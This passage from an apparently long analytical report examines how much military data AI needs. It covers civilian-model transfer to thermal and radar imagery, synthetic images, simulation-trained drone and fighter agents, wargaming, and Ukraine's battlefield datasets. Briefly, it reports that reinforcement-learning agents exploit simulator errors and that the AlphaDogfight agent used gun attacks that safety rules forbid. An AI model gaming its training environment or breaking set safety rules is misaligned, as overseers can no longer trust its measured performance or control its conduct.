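Lieutenant General Shanahan had reached a similar view from experience. He told Breaking Defense in *Exclusive Pentagon's AI Problem Is Dirty Data* (2019) that civilian image libraries were too clean to teach a model about a war zone. CSET was therefore about half right about camera images. Civilian models do carry over, since they find some tanks without having trained on these recordings, but none of those tested here would be safe to rely on without modification.

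### Heat and radar

Thermal cameras record heat, so their images show shapes but no true colours. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 vision-language models on about 55,000 questions about thermal images. When counting people in street scenes, a small Qwen model was off by 3.55 people on average. Fine-tuning on thermal images reduced its error to 1.85, close to the human annotators' 1.73. A Qwen model about thirty times larger did no better than the small untuned model on most temperature questions.

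But in the same test SAM-3, a small model for picking out objects, was off by only 2.07 people without any thermal fine-tuning. Choosing a better-suited civilian model gave most of the improvement that thermal data had given Qwen. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models they tried, estimated the temperature at a marked point better than people did.

Drawing a box around each object seems to transfer worse than counting. *Thermal-Det* (2026) compares detectors on thermal road scenes without using any labelled thermal images for training. Two civilian detectors reached average precisions of 8.1 and 4.8 percent, and the paper's own detector, trained on artificial thermal images and unlabelled real ones, reached 9.6 percent. Gains of that size would not help a gunner much. In *MonoIR-RS* (2026), fine-tuning a model that matches overhead infrared images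 with captions raised its success rate from 6.4 to 19.2 percent, but the paper leaves real sensor data to future work. A review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), gives a likely reason for such results: the models learned to link words with colour pictures, and those links may fit heat images badly.

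Radar is the hardest case. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes recorded along a flight path, works at night and in nearly all weather, but its images are full of grainy noise, and the same vehicle can look quite different from another angle. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a study from the US Air Force's research laboratory, tested sixteen image models on ten tasks of recognising ground vehicles in radar images. It first used each model unchanged, with the nearest-example method.

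The largest civilian model, with 6.7 billion parameters, got 34.4 percent right on average. A model nearly eighty times smaller, with 86 million parameters, got 29.5 percent. Inkawhich then continued pretraining the small model on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other collections, and its average rose to 61.6 percent. Adding 68,000 unlabelled images from the collection behind seven of the ten tasks raised it to 79.6 percent. This last figure is somewhat inflated, because some of those images also appear, with labels, in the tests. Even so, the results are consistent with a large transfer gap, since a modest amount of radar data helped far more than a large increase in civilian pretraining.

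Fine-tuning on labelled examples can make up for a poor starting point. Inkawhich fine-tuned the small model with LoRA from three starting points on a task with 40 types of vehicle. The table shows the percentage each version got right.

| Pretraining | 10 labelled images per type | 50 | 100 | 500 | All (about 1,700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian photographs only | 14.8 | 39.7 | 61.5 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
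| Plus unlabelled radar images from elsewhere | 22.1 | 45.5 | 60.5 | 90.1 | 98.6 |
| Plus unlabelled images from the same collection | 51.7 | 74.3 | 82.7 | 96.1 | 99.4 |

Inkawhich found that the starting point hardly matters with 1,700 labelled images per type. With ten per type, unlabelled images from the right collection more than triple the score, and a developer without them would need between 50 and 100 labels per type to match it. Counting only labelled hours therefore undervalues an unlabelled archive, provided that developers can access it.

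Those high scores also depend on test images that resemble the training images. When the training images had simple backgrounds and the test images had cluttered ones, the civilian model got 23 percent right after LoRA fine-tuning, and the best radar-pretrained model got 47.6 percent. An army that moves from a desert to a city would probably see a similar drop.

More labelled data does not guarantee good results either. In *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models*, Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues (2026) used about 455,000 labelled radar images of civilian vehicles in Ohio, in ten classes. An unchanged civilian model with a simple classifier on top got 26.9 percent right, and fine-tuning it on the radar images raised this to 29.8 percent. Using optical pictures of the same classes as a guide during training raised it to 33.3 percent. Four fifths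 of the training images were sedans and only 353 showed articulated lorries, which explains some of the poor result. The rest is probably due to the sensor, since small, noisy images may not contain enough detail to tell a sedan from an SUV. Counting all light vehicles as one class raised the best method's score to 52.2 percent.

CSET's claim holds up well for radar, and to a lesser degree for thermal images, if it refers to using civilian models without further training. *SARVLM* (2025) reports that models trained on ordinary photographs matched radar images and captions correctly less than half a percent of the time. Civilian models are clearly usable as a starting point for fine-tuning, but it is less clear how much their civilian pretraining contributes. An older radar model with only 11 million parameters averaged 60.3 percent in Inkawhich's first test, almost the same as his civilian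 model with extra radar pretraining, so the radar images may account for most of the accuracy.

### Language models

CSET's claim mostly doesn't hold for language, as the Pentagon's wide use of commercial chatbots suggests. A model trained on much of the public internet can summarise a report or draft an order even if its training data included no military documents. Some fine-tuning may still help with jargon or secret procedures, though an operator can often include the relevant manual in the prompt instead.

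Such a model lacks facts. The style and reasoning of a staff paper are like the mathematics papers in Barnett's datasets, which the model could largely handle from its pretraining. The question of which trucks in a battalion are fit to drive this morning is more like the invented encyclopedia in those datasets, because no public text contains the answer. Fine-tuning on last month's maintenance records wouldn't solve this, since the answer has changed in the meantime. The usual remedy is to have software look up the current records and add them to the question.

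So the need for military data moves from training the model to using it, and it is no easier to meet there. In an essay in War on the Rocks, an analyst needs 28 days to get the data for a single question into usable form. A chatbot could cut the writing to a few minutes without shortening those 28 days.

### Data for training, for inference and for testing

An official who says that AI needs more data may mean training data, inference data or test data. Training data is the set of examples a model learns from. Inference data is what the model works on in use, such as this morning's sonar recording or maintenance records. Test data is a set of examples with known answers that engineers keep out of training to measure how often the model is wrong.

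Pretraining reduces only the need for training data, and a model still needs current data when it is in use. A recognition model can't find a mine in an area that no sensor has scanned, however much it learned beforehand, and a planning assistant working from old reports will give outdated advice. Supplying current data requires sensors, working networks and permission to use the files.

Test data has to come from the setting where the model will be used, to show how well it works there. A test set can be far smaller than a training set. Hirsch and colleagues trained on 455,000 images and tested on 770. But the reliability required sets a minimum size. Suppose a navy wants to be 95 percent sure that a model misses fewer than one mine in a hundred. It then needs recordings of about 300 different mines, and the model has to find every one ($0.99^{300}$ is just under 0.05). If the model misses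 any, the navy needs recordings of more mines. It would also need a new test set for murky water or a new type of mine, which are the cases with the fewest recordings.

Pretrained models make testing harder in one way. Their training data includes so much public material that it may already contain a published test, as it contained the Enron emails in Barnett's case. A good score may then partly reflect memorization. Liezenga and colleagues could rule this out because only their project's partners have the 3,316 frames. An armed force that adopts a new commercial model every few months needs unpublished recordings with reliable labels to test each one, even if it never trains a model of its own.

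## Can synthetic images and simulation fill the gap?

An armed force that has too few pictures of a tank can add synthetic data, meaning training examples made by software, and one that can't afford to crash a thousand drones can train its AI in a simulator. Both methods work up to a point. Synthetic data improves military image recognition when real pictures are very few, and simulators have trained AI agents that beat champion drone racers and that fly fighter aircraft. But someone still has to check the results against recordings from the real world.

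### Two ways to make a picture

The older method is rendering. A designer builds a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, and software places it in a scene and calculates what a camera would see. Engineers can then change the angle, distance, paint and background as often as they like. Because the software places the vehicle, it can label every picture correctly with almost no extra work. That helps a force with few people cleared to label secret images. But the designer has to know what the vehicle looks like from all sides.

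The newer method uses a diffusion model. As Meier (2025) explains in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, developers add random noise to real images step by step and train the model to remove it. The finished model can then turn pure noise into a new picture, guided by a written description. It needs no 3D model, but it relies on its training images, which usually included few howitzers.

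To compare the methods, researchers train an object detector on the pictures and measure its mean average precision (mAP). A detector draws a box around each object, names its class and gives a confidence. A box counts as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the true one enough. The usual test divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and requires at least 0.5. For each class, researchers then rank the detections by confidence. At each correct detection they note the precision $p_i$, the share of detections so far that are correct. With $n$ real objects in a class and $K$ classes,

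$$AP=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}p_i,\qquad mAP=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}AP_k$$

Suppose the test pictures show four Leopard tanks, and the detector reports four, of which the third is wrong. The precisions at the correct detections are 1, 1 and 0.75. The Leopard it missed adds nothing, so the average precision is 2.75/4, or about 69 percent. (Some programs smooth the precisions first, which changes the result slightly.)

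### Eight photographs of a tank

TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, has published the most useful test of both methods on military vehicles. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) used 959 real photographs from the web, covering 15 classes of vehicle, including the Leopard, the BTR-80 troop carrier and a Scania lorry. The researchers trained a detector on 8 or 24 of these photographs per class and tested every version on the same 449 real images.

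The researchers added 150 generated images per class, 150 rendered ones, or both to some training sets. They fine-tuned the generator on the same 8 or 24 photographs used to train the detector, so the generator required no extra photographs. The table gives the mAP in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training images | 8 real images per class | 24 real images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
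| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated and rendered | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, rendered, and generated from outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Generated images added 8.0 points when there were 8 real images per class, but only 2.8 when there were 24. Synthetic images did poorly without real ones, with rendered images alone giving a score of just 26.6.

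The last row shows the effect of structural guidance. The generator often produced images from the wrong viewpoint. When the prompt described a half-hidden vehicle seen at an angle, the image tended to show one from the front. Fokkinga and colleagues therefore also gave the generator outlines taken from 3D models. With 8 real images per class, the outlines raised the score by 4.1 points for generated images alone and by 5.1 points for generated and real images together. With 24 real images per class, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 2.3, and the researchers found no clear benefit.

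The best mixture with 8 real images per class scored 82.7, almost as high as 24 real images per class with no synthetic ones. In this test, synthetic images replaced about 16 photographs of each vehicle, or about 240 in all. That is modestly useful for vehicles whose photographs anyone can find on the web, and would be much more useful for a vehicle that only a few people have photographed.

Developers had pretrained both the detector and the generator on large collections of mostly civilian pictures, and TNO used more computing power to tune a separate generator for each vehicle. In this experiment, pretraining and computing power therefore substituted for data. The result also fits the transfer laws described earlier, under which pretraining helps most when examples of the task are scarcest.

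The figure of 8 real images also slightly understates how many were used. Fokkinga and colleagues used another 10 per class to choose the best version of each detector during training. Together with the test set, that makes 599 real images for choosing and testing, against 120 for training. The test was also fairly easy. Most photographs were close-ups, so the vehicles were easy to find, and most of the difficulty was in telling one type from another. Detecting vehicles at a treeline two kilometres from a drone's camera is harder.

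### Why a real photograph is usually worth more

A developer who is short of images can also look for more real ones. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues compared this with generating images in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024). Their generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was trained on about two billion captioned web images. For each of five recognition tasks, they fine-tuned a pretrained image model on either new images from the generator or relevant real images from its training data.

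On one task, naming types of aircraft, the pretrained model got 64.9 percent right before this extra training, 68.7 percent after training on 139,000 generated images, and 82.7 percent after training on the same number of real ones. Real images matched or beat generated ones on all five tasks, and on some tasks the generated ones made the model worse. Generating more images did not close the gap. Geng and colleagues attribute it to blurs and other faults in the generated images, and to errors in the details that distinguish one class from another.

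Information theory gives a reason to expect this. Let $W$ be the world, $X$ the photographs a generator learned from, and $Z$ the pictures it makes. If $Z$ depends on the world only through $X$, then

$$I(W;Z)\le I(W;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much can be learned about one thing from the other. A generator can recombine its photographs in useful ways, but it can't add a fact about a vehicle that they lacked. A 3D model can, because its designer may have worked from drawings or measurements. This may be part of why, with 8 real images per class, rendering added 14.9 points in TNO's experiment and generation 8.0. Fokkinga and colleagues put the difference down to better coverage of shapes and viewpoints.

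The comparison has limits. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is old, and newer generators produce much better images. Searching for real pictures also fails where none are public. Geng and colleagues cite an earlier study of medical scans in which a generator adapted to real scans produced better training data than a web search did. A secret radar vehicle is probably more like the medical case, and a Leopard more like the aircraft. Meier expects armed forces to use masses of generated images for deception, so web photographs will also need more checking in future to keep those images out of training data.

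Four TNO researchers and a colleague from the Swedish defence research agency FOI have also reviewed why models trained on synthetic images do worse on real ones, a problem known as the simulation-to-reality gap. Hofmeijer and colleagues trace it to differences in how objects look, in the sensor, in the background and in how a scene is put together. For instance, synthetic images tend to have less variety in their fine texture. A detector may also learn to recognise a tank by a rendering flaw that is missing from real photographs.

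A few real pictures help a great deal, possibly because they break such false associations. The review cites evidence that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. If so, a few photographs could correct how the detector combines features without teaching it edges and textures again. The review also reports that varied pictures often work better than realistic ones. It may therefore help to show the tank in unrealistic lighting against a random background, so that real scenes look like one more variation to the detector. Hofmeijer and colleagues doubt that the gap will ever close completely, because nobody can list in advance everything that will appear in a real scene.

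### Learning to fly in a simulator

Simulation can do more for steering, because the learner produces its own data. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Its rule for choosing an action from what it observes is the policy, $\pi$. Training looks for a policy with a high expected total reward:

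$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for more. For a racing drone, the reward might rise as the drone nears the next gate and fall sharply when it crashes. A simulator can run many copies of the drone at once, faster than real time, and crashes damage no hardware. Nobody has to record or label flights by human pilots.

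For an agent of this kind, the simulation-to-reality gap is $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$, its reward in the simulator minus its reward in the real world. The gap is usually positive, because training favours whatever works in the simulator, including tricks that depend on the simulator's errors. If the simulated motors respond instantly, the agent will learn turns that real motors can't follow. Engineers can narrow the gap by training the agent on many slightly different versions of the physics, so that it doesn't rely on any one of them, and by correcting the simulator with measurements from the real machine.

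In 2023, researchers from the University of Zurich and Intel described in *Nature* a system called Swift that learned in simulation to fly a small racing drone. This took about an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers then flew the real drone a few times, measured how its motion and its estimates of its position differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator and trained Swift further. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. However, it had not learned to recover from a crash, and its vision relied on the course looking as it had during training.

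At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout race. The organisers set up the course, so the team could not arrange the conditions to suit its drone. However, the gates on a race course don't move, and no one tries to blind the drone's camera, as an enemy might in combat.

### From AlphaDogfight to the F-16

The best-known military case began entirely in software. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered AI agents in simulated gun fights between F-16 fighters. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The pilot fought in a virtual-reality headset, while the agent received its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor provides. The agent also made head-on gun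 attacks that safety rules forbid in training.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved such agents to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and carries safety pilots. Within a year of first installing them, the teams flew the first practice dogfights between an AI-controlled fighter and a human pilot, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. DARPA did not announce who won. The teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, which is a lot of work for agents that could already fly in simulation. The laboratory does not break these changes down, so we can't tell how many corrected errors in the simulator.

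Later flights have replaced more of the simulation with real equipment. In 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond visual range, including against another real Gripen. In February 2026, an agent on the X-62A evaded a simulated missile, according to AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026). Stickney's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* says the developers had trained the agent in large synthetic environments. The test is good evidence that the agent could fly the manoeuvre in a real aircraft, but whether a real missile would have missed depends on how well the software imitated one.

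The X-62A intercepts announced in August 2026 used a real sensor and a real target. The AI agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the agent used live data from an infrared search and track pod. The target was a T-38 training jet, according to Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026). An infrared sensor detects heat and gives a target's direction but does not directly measure its distance, so the agent had much less than the perfect information available in 2020.

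If all 27 intercepts succeeded and each was an independent trial, a tester could be 95 percent sure only that the failure rate in those conditions was below about 10.5 percent ($0.895^{27}$ is about 0.05). The conditions also did not include an enemy pilot doing his best to escape.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced the first AI-controlled flight of an F-16 from the regular fleet, fitted with an autonomy kit named VENOM. A test pilot took off, handed control to the software and took it back for the landing. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who runs the programme, told Aerospace America that the agents fly under "exactly the same conditions" as human pilots in training. DARPA's *AIR* sets out a plan to develop software for fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range on crewed F-16s, then transfer it to an uncrewed combat aircraft. These fights depend more on who detects whom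 than on tight turns, and detection is harder to simulate.

### An enemy is harder to simulate than the air

A combat simulator has to calculate how the situation $s$ changes from one moment to the next:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,b_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is what one's own side does and $b_t$ is what the enemy does. The function $f$ is largely physics. Engineers know the equations of flight and can measure lift, drag and engine thrust in wind tunnels and test flights. Small errors remain, but an agent that observes its own motion can correct for many of them. The air also behaves the same way after an agent has learned to fly in it.

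No equation gives $b_t$, so engineers have to guess what the enemy will do, what equipment he will use and how he will respond once he has seen the new system. They can let an agent practise against copies of itself, as developers do for board games. The agent may then find tactics that no human has tried, but only with the weapons, sensors and rules in the simulator, so it won't discover a decoy that the simulator can't represent. The problem also changes during a war, as it has several times at the front in Ukraine.

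Jamming is partly physics and partly enemy behaviour. The way a radio signal weakens with distance is well understood, but an enemy keeps secret which frequencies he will jam, how strongly and from where. C4ISRNET reports that in a trial in Alaska, one American drone repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed and eventually crashed into a hill. The drone may have had little or no AI, but its makers had evidently not prepared it for that much interference. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, similarly argue that a recognition system that excels in clear weather may fail in fog or against camouflage meant to fool it. They want its data kept up to date as enemies adapt.

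The Pentagon is still putting more effort into simulation. Hegseth's January strategy includes a simulation programme called Ender's Foundry, which is meant to ensure that American forces "stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries". The strategy (Department of War) also calls for "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". It does not define them, but presumably developers and units in the field would both use the simulators and send back corrections. If so, the sim-ops loop is the more valuable, because it brings in operational data. The first demonstration was due by 9 July 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any results, and Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts have urged its renamed AI office to tell the public more about its work.

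More is known about a wargaming system called WarMatrix, though nothing public ties it to Ender's Foundry. In August 2026 the software company Code Metal won 80 million dollars to add AI to it, after an earlier 17 million for a first usable version, according to Fortune (2026). The system coordinates older, trusted simulators. Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract* relays the company's promise that staffs will develop and compare courses of action in hours instead of months. Faster runs let planners try more options but don't improve the assumptions about the enemy, and planners may well trust a bad assumption more after running it many times.

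One remedy is to add human players to the simulations. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a planned tournament in which Marines and other service members would fight an AI-controlled adversary in simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier groups. Recordings of these games would at least capture how people respond to an AI opponent. But American Marines may not act as Chinese officers would, and players who are in no danger may behave differently than they would in combat.

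Another idea is to have language models play the enemy. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that this will work, because even a model that imitated human decisions would not capture how strangely people behave. The objection in *Position* (Matlin, 2026) seems stronger. In an open-ended wargame, a language model may choose both what a side attempts and what happens next, so its mistakes about war become facts in the game. Matlin argues that such games should not inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that for now they should be used to find faults in AI agents that influence decisions.

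### Real data for checking the simulator

Simulation removes much of the need for practice flights, crash data and thousands of photographs of a known vehicle from every angle and in every light. Developers still need to know what the vehicle looks like, how the aircraft responds and what the sensor records. They can often get these facts from a few good measurements, as the Zurich team did. Data from real operations matters most for the enemy's equipment and habits, where it also goes out of date fastest.

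A simulator can also make real tests go further. Suppose a tester flies $n$ real missions, simulates the same missions, and finds a correlation $\rho$ between the real and simulated results. The tester can then simulate a very large number of other missions and use the real ones to correct the average. Compared with using the real missions alone, this reduces the variance of the estimated success rate from $\sigma^2/n$ to

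$$(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single real result. With a correlation of 0.9, 19 real missions are as informative as 100 would be without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.5, the tester still needs 75. A good simulator therefore saves a great deal of testing and a mediocre one rather little, and only real missions can show which of the two a force has. For a jammer that nobody has yet met there are no pairs of results to compare, so $\rho$ is unknown.

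Artificial images can also help test detectors. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which simulated scenes reproduced many of the trends found in real tests. Such scenes can show how well a detector performs in heavier fog or when a tank is half hidden, but the reliability of the conclusions depends on how closely the simulation matches the real setting.

Real checks need aircraft, test ranges and independent testers as well as recordings. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* reports that the Air Force is upgrading the X-62A for more work of this kind. But the Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has sharply reduced its agency-wide testing and evaluation of major weapons. If those cuts reach AI, developers will have fewer people to check a growing number of simulated results.

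## What has Ukraine's battlefield data made possible?

Ukraine's battlefield data has let software find most of the Russian equipment that appears in drone video, and it has helped many small companies train drones that intercept other drones. It probably contributed less to AI's best-known success in this war, the rise in the share of attack drones that reach their targets. That rise came largely from cheap guidance modules that need little military data. Ukraine is still the best available test of what plentiful operational data can do, because its forces have labelled more recordings of a large modern war than any other force is known to have.

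### Five million labelled frames

More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, recording many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. Much of this footage goes into DELTA, the software that gives Ukrainian units a shared live map of the battlefield. The map also uses data from acoustic sensors and intercepted Russian messages.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, written by former Ukrainian government adviser Kateryna Bondar in March 2025, describes how the labelling of battlefield footage began. In 2022 a group of volunteers, later called the Avengers team, collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to recognise Russian vehicles. After the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, the cameras and models lost much of their use. Drone video shows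 vehicles from different angles and at different sizes, so the team needed new training data. It wrote common rules for labelling and brought in volunteers and companies because the defence ministry had too few people for the work. It also built a separate test set that includes tanks hidden in bushes or under nets.

By August 2026 the collection held 5 million labelled frames, mostly from DELTA, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. At 30 frames a second, that is about 46 hours of video, which 9,000 drones filming at once would record in 19 seconds. Labelling everything would be wasteful, since neighbouring frames are almost identical, and frames from tens of thousands of flights are worth much more than 46 hours from a single drone. Still, the size of the training set clearly does not depend on how much Ukraine records.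 A developer who builds AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that the difficulty is getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data.

Foreign companies have also obtained raw footage. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would train AI models on 500,000 hours of drone video. Steckler gives about the same figure for the driving data of the robotaxi company Waymo, and argues that nothing comparable exists for unfamiliar military environments. The footage from the front in Ukraine now comes close to Waymo's data in hours, although a small drone's camera captures much less than a car's cameras and radars.

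### Training without taking the data away

In January 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and its partners opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform that runs on Palantir's software. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes the platform's first contents as visual and thermal recordings of flying targets, including the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. Ukrainian companies can apply for access and must pass a security check.

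On 12 March, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, offered allies access to Ukraine's battlefield data as well, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Foreign developers send their training and testing code to the ministry's platform, where it runs on the relevant part of the data. They cannot copy the data, an official explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. To protect soldiers who are still fighting, the ministry also removes identifying details and delays the data's release, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026).

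More than 100 Ukrainian companies were using the Brave1 Dataroom in June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. By late November there were more than 130, and they had developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, according to *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. The magazine also reported that the ministry was about to merge the Dataroom with Avengers Labs, the platform that holds the 5 million frames. These figures don't show how well any of the models work or how many have reached a unit.

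Foreign partners have produced fewer results so far. Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April and signed one with Britain in August (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Denmark has since joined. In September the British defence ministry was still inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data. The first British product turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard a defence site against protesters and spies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. This is not evidence that Ukrainian data improves other countries' drones.

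### Finding targets in video

The large dataset has most clearly helped find targets in drone video. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, a system trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. CSIS found that no commercial product could do this in 2022. The software also ranks the streams so that analysts watch those showing fighting instead of footage from drones crossing empty fields. When CSIS described the system in 2025, people still did most of the classifying and logging.

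The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* had already given the 70 percent figure in May 2025. The figure is the same now, although the ministry has since added data and the number of streams has grown. Further labelled frames may now add little, or they may add a lot while Russian troops have become equally better at hiding. The two figures may also measure different things, because the older one covers vehicles and equipment and the newer one covers all targets. The ministry gives no false alarm rate with either, and a system can always find more targets by raising more false alarms.

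### Reaching the target

Most Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are cheap and steered by video. Russian jammers often protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, so the pilot loses contact with the drone in the last seconds before impact. A guidance module lets the pilot mark the target from outside that circle.

CSIS reports that this raises the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they are estimates, not trial results, and some of the companies sell such systems. The figures also include drones that land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may leave a tank damaged but repairable.

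The comparison depends heavily on the pilot. In the same study, frontline operators said that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. If a drone costs $c$, a module costs $m$ and the chance of success is $p$, the expected cost of one hit is

$$\frac{c+m}{p}$$

Suppose the drone costs 500 dollars and the module 300, the price that Steckler gives. (CSIS was told 50 to 100 dollars for a module from the same company.) Without the module, an average pilot with a 15 percent success rate spends about 3,300 dollars per hit, and a skilled pilot with a 40 percent success rate spends 1,250. If the module raises the rate to 75 percent, both spend about 1,070. The skilled pilot saves little, so the module mostly replaces skill. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use such systems in half an hour to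 a day, so AI has eased a shortage of trained pilots.

Steckler writes that every unmanned system in the war still needs at least one pilot. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, which makes the modules, called the state of drone swarming "overstated". AI-enhanced drones were rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine now wants computer vision on every drone at the front. Interception may be closest to full automation. The ministry said in June 2026 that one company had automated 95 percent of the process.

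### Large datasets or small models?

A guidance module of this kind needs fairly little battlefield data, because it tracks and steers towards the patch of the image that the pilot has marked, without having to identify what the patch shows. Other modules recognise targets, but even they don't always need military recordings for training. The Ukrainian company ZIR System trained its model on openly available data. CSIS reports that the model detects infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks, and locks on from a kilometre away.

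Ukrainian developers generally prefer small models and small datasets. A small model runs on a cheap chip, and engineers can retrain it quickly when something changes. Much of the training data comes from a company's own missions or from social media. The Avengers team, which has the big dataset, also found that several small models for particular cameras and drones were far more accurate than one model for everything. The team's archive is valuable partly because a developer can pick out a few thousand suitable frames.

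The order of events also suggests that large shared datasets were not the main cause of the higher strike rate, because CSIS published its estimate ten months before the Dataroom opened. Some approved developers were already training on Avengers data when the estimate was published, so the dates don't rule out a contribution. The CSIS study attributes the increase to drones no longer needing constant steering or a stable radio link, although Breaking Defense (2025) summarised the study as if retraining public models on frontline data had made drones three to four times as likely to hit.

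Constant testing is the other likely cause. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that the ministry's Iron Range test site ran more than 550 tests in its first year, and that a new product can go from an idea to a trial in real conditions within weeks. Several people in the industry told Euromaidan Press that the choice of problem matters more than the data. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drone navigation systems, said that AI engineers given the data without a clear purpose wouldn't know what to do with it.

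### Russia's Lancet

Russia is fighting the same war with a less organised archive. Analysts told Euromaidan Press that it has no equivalent of DELTA yet, that its existing systems mostly serve higher commands, and that a lack of cloud storage has kept it from saving much of its drone footage. Even so, it has quickly improved one of its main weapons.

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area and dive at a target. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that it costs 30,000 to 35,000 dollars and that open-source trackers documented about 2,800 strikes through mid-2024. Russia claims a hit rate of 77.7 percent, but outsiders can't check this because Russia keeps its failures secret and trackers can count only strikes that leave public evidence. Comparing this rate with the Ukrainian estimate of 70 to 80 percent would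 mean little, because the Lancet costs dozens of times as much as an FPV drone and the two sides may count hits differently.

The Lancet improved through feedback from its operators. When they complained about short range, a weak warhead or vulnerable communications, engineers at the manufacturer, ZALA, responded within weeks. Lancets that analysts examined up to early 2026 had better antennas, stronger warheads and clearer video links. Such changes require operators who report what went wrong and a factory that can act on it, rather than millions of labelled frames. Russia made these changes under sanctions, using smuggled Western chips.

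Ruzic argues that scarcity made Russian weapons deadlier by forcing their makers to favour speed and low cost. This is probably partly true, but the Lancet is a single programme, and it attracted attention because it worked. Ruzic also concedes that shortages of Western parts disrupted production and lowered quality. The Lancet shows that a force can improve a weapon quickly without a well-organised archive, though such an archive might still have helped.

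### American drones that failed first

American drones sent to Ukraine were well engineered but had had little exposure to heavy jamming. Skydio's X2 used fixed radio frequencies because the company had designed it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. Russian jamming cut the drone's links and shortened its range, which hurt Skydio's reputation among Ukrainian troops. Skydio told CSIS that it had warned of this weakness.

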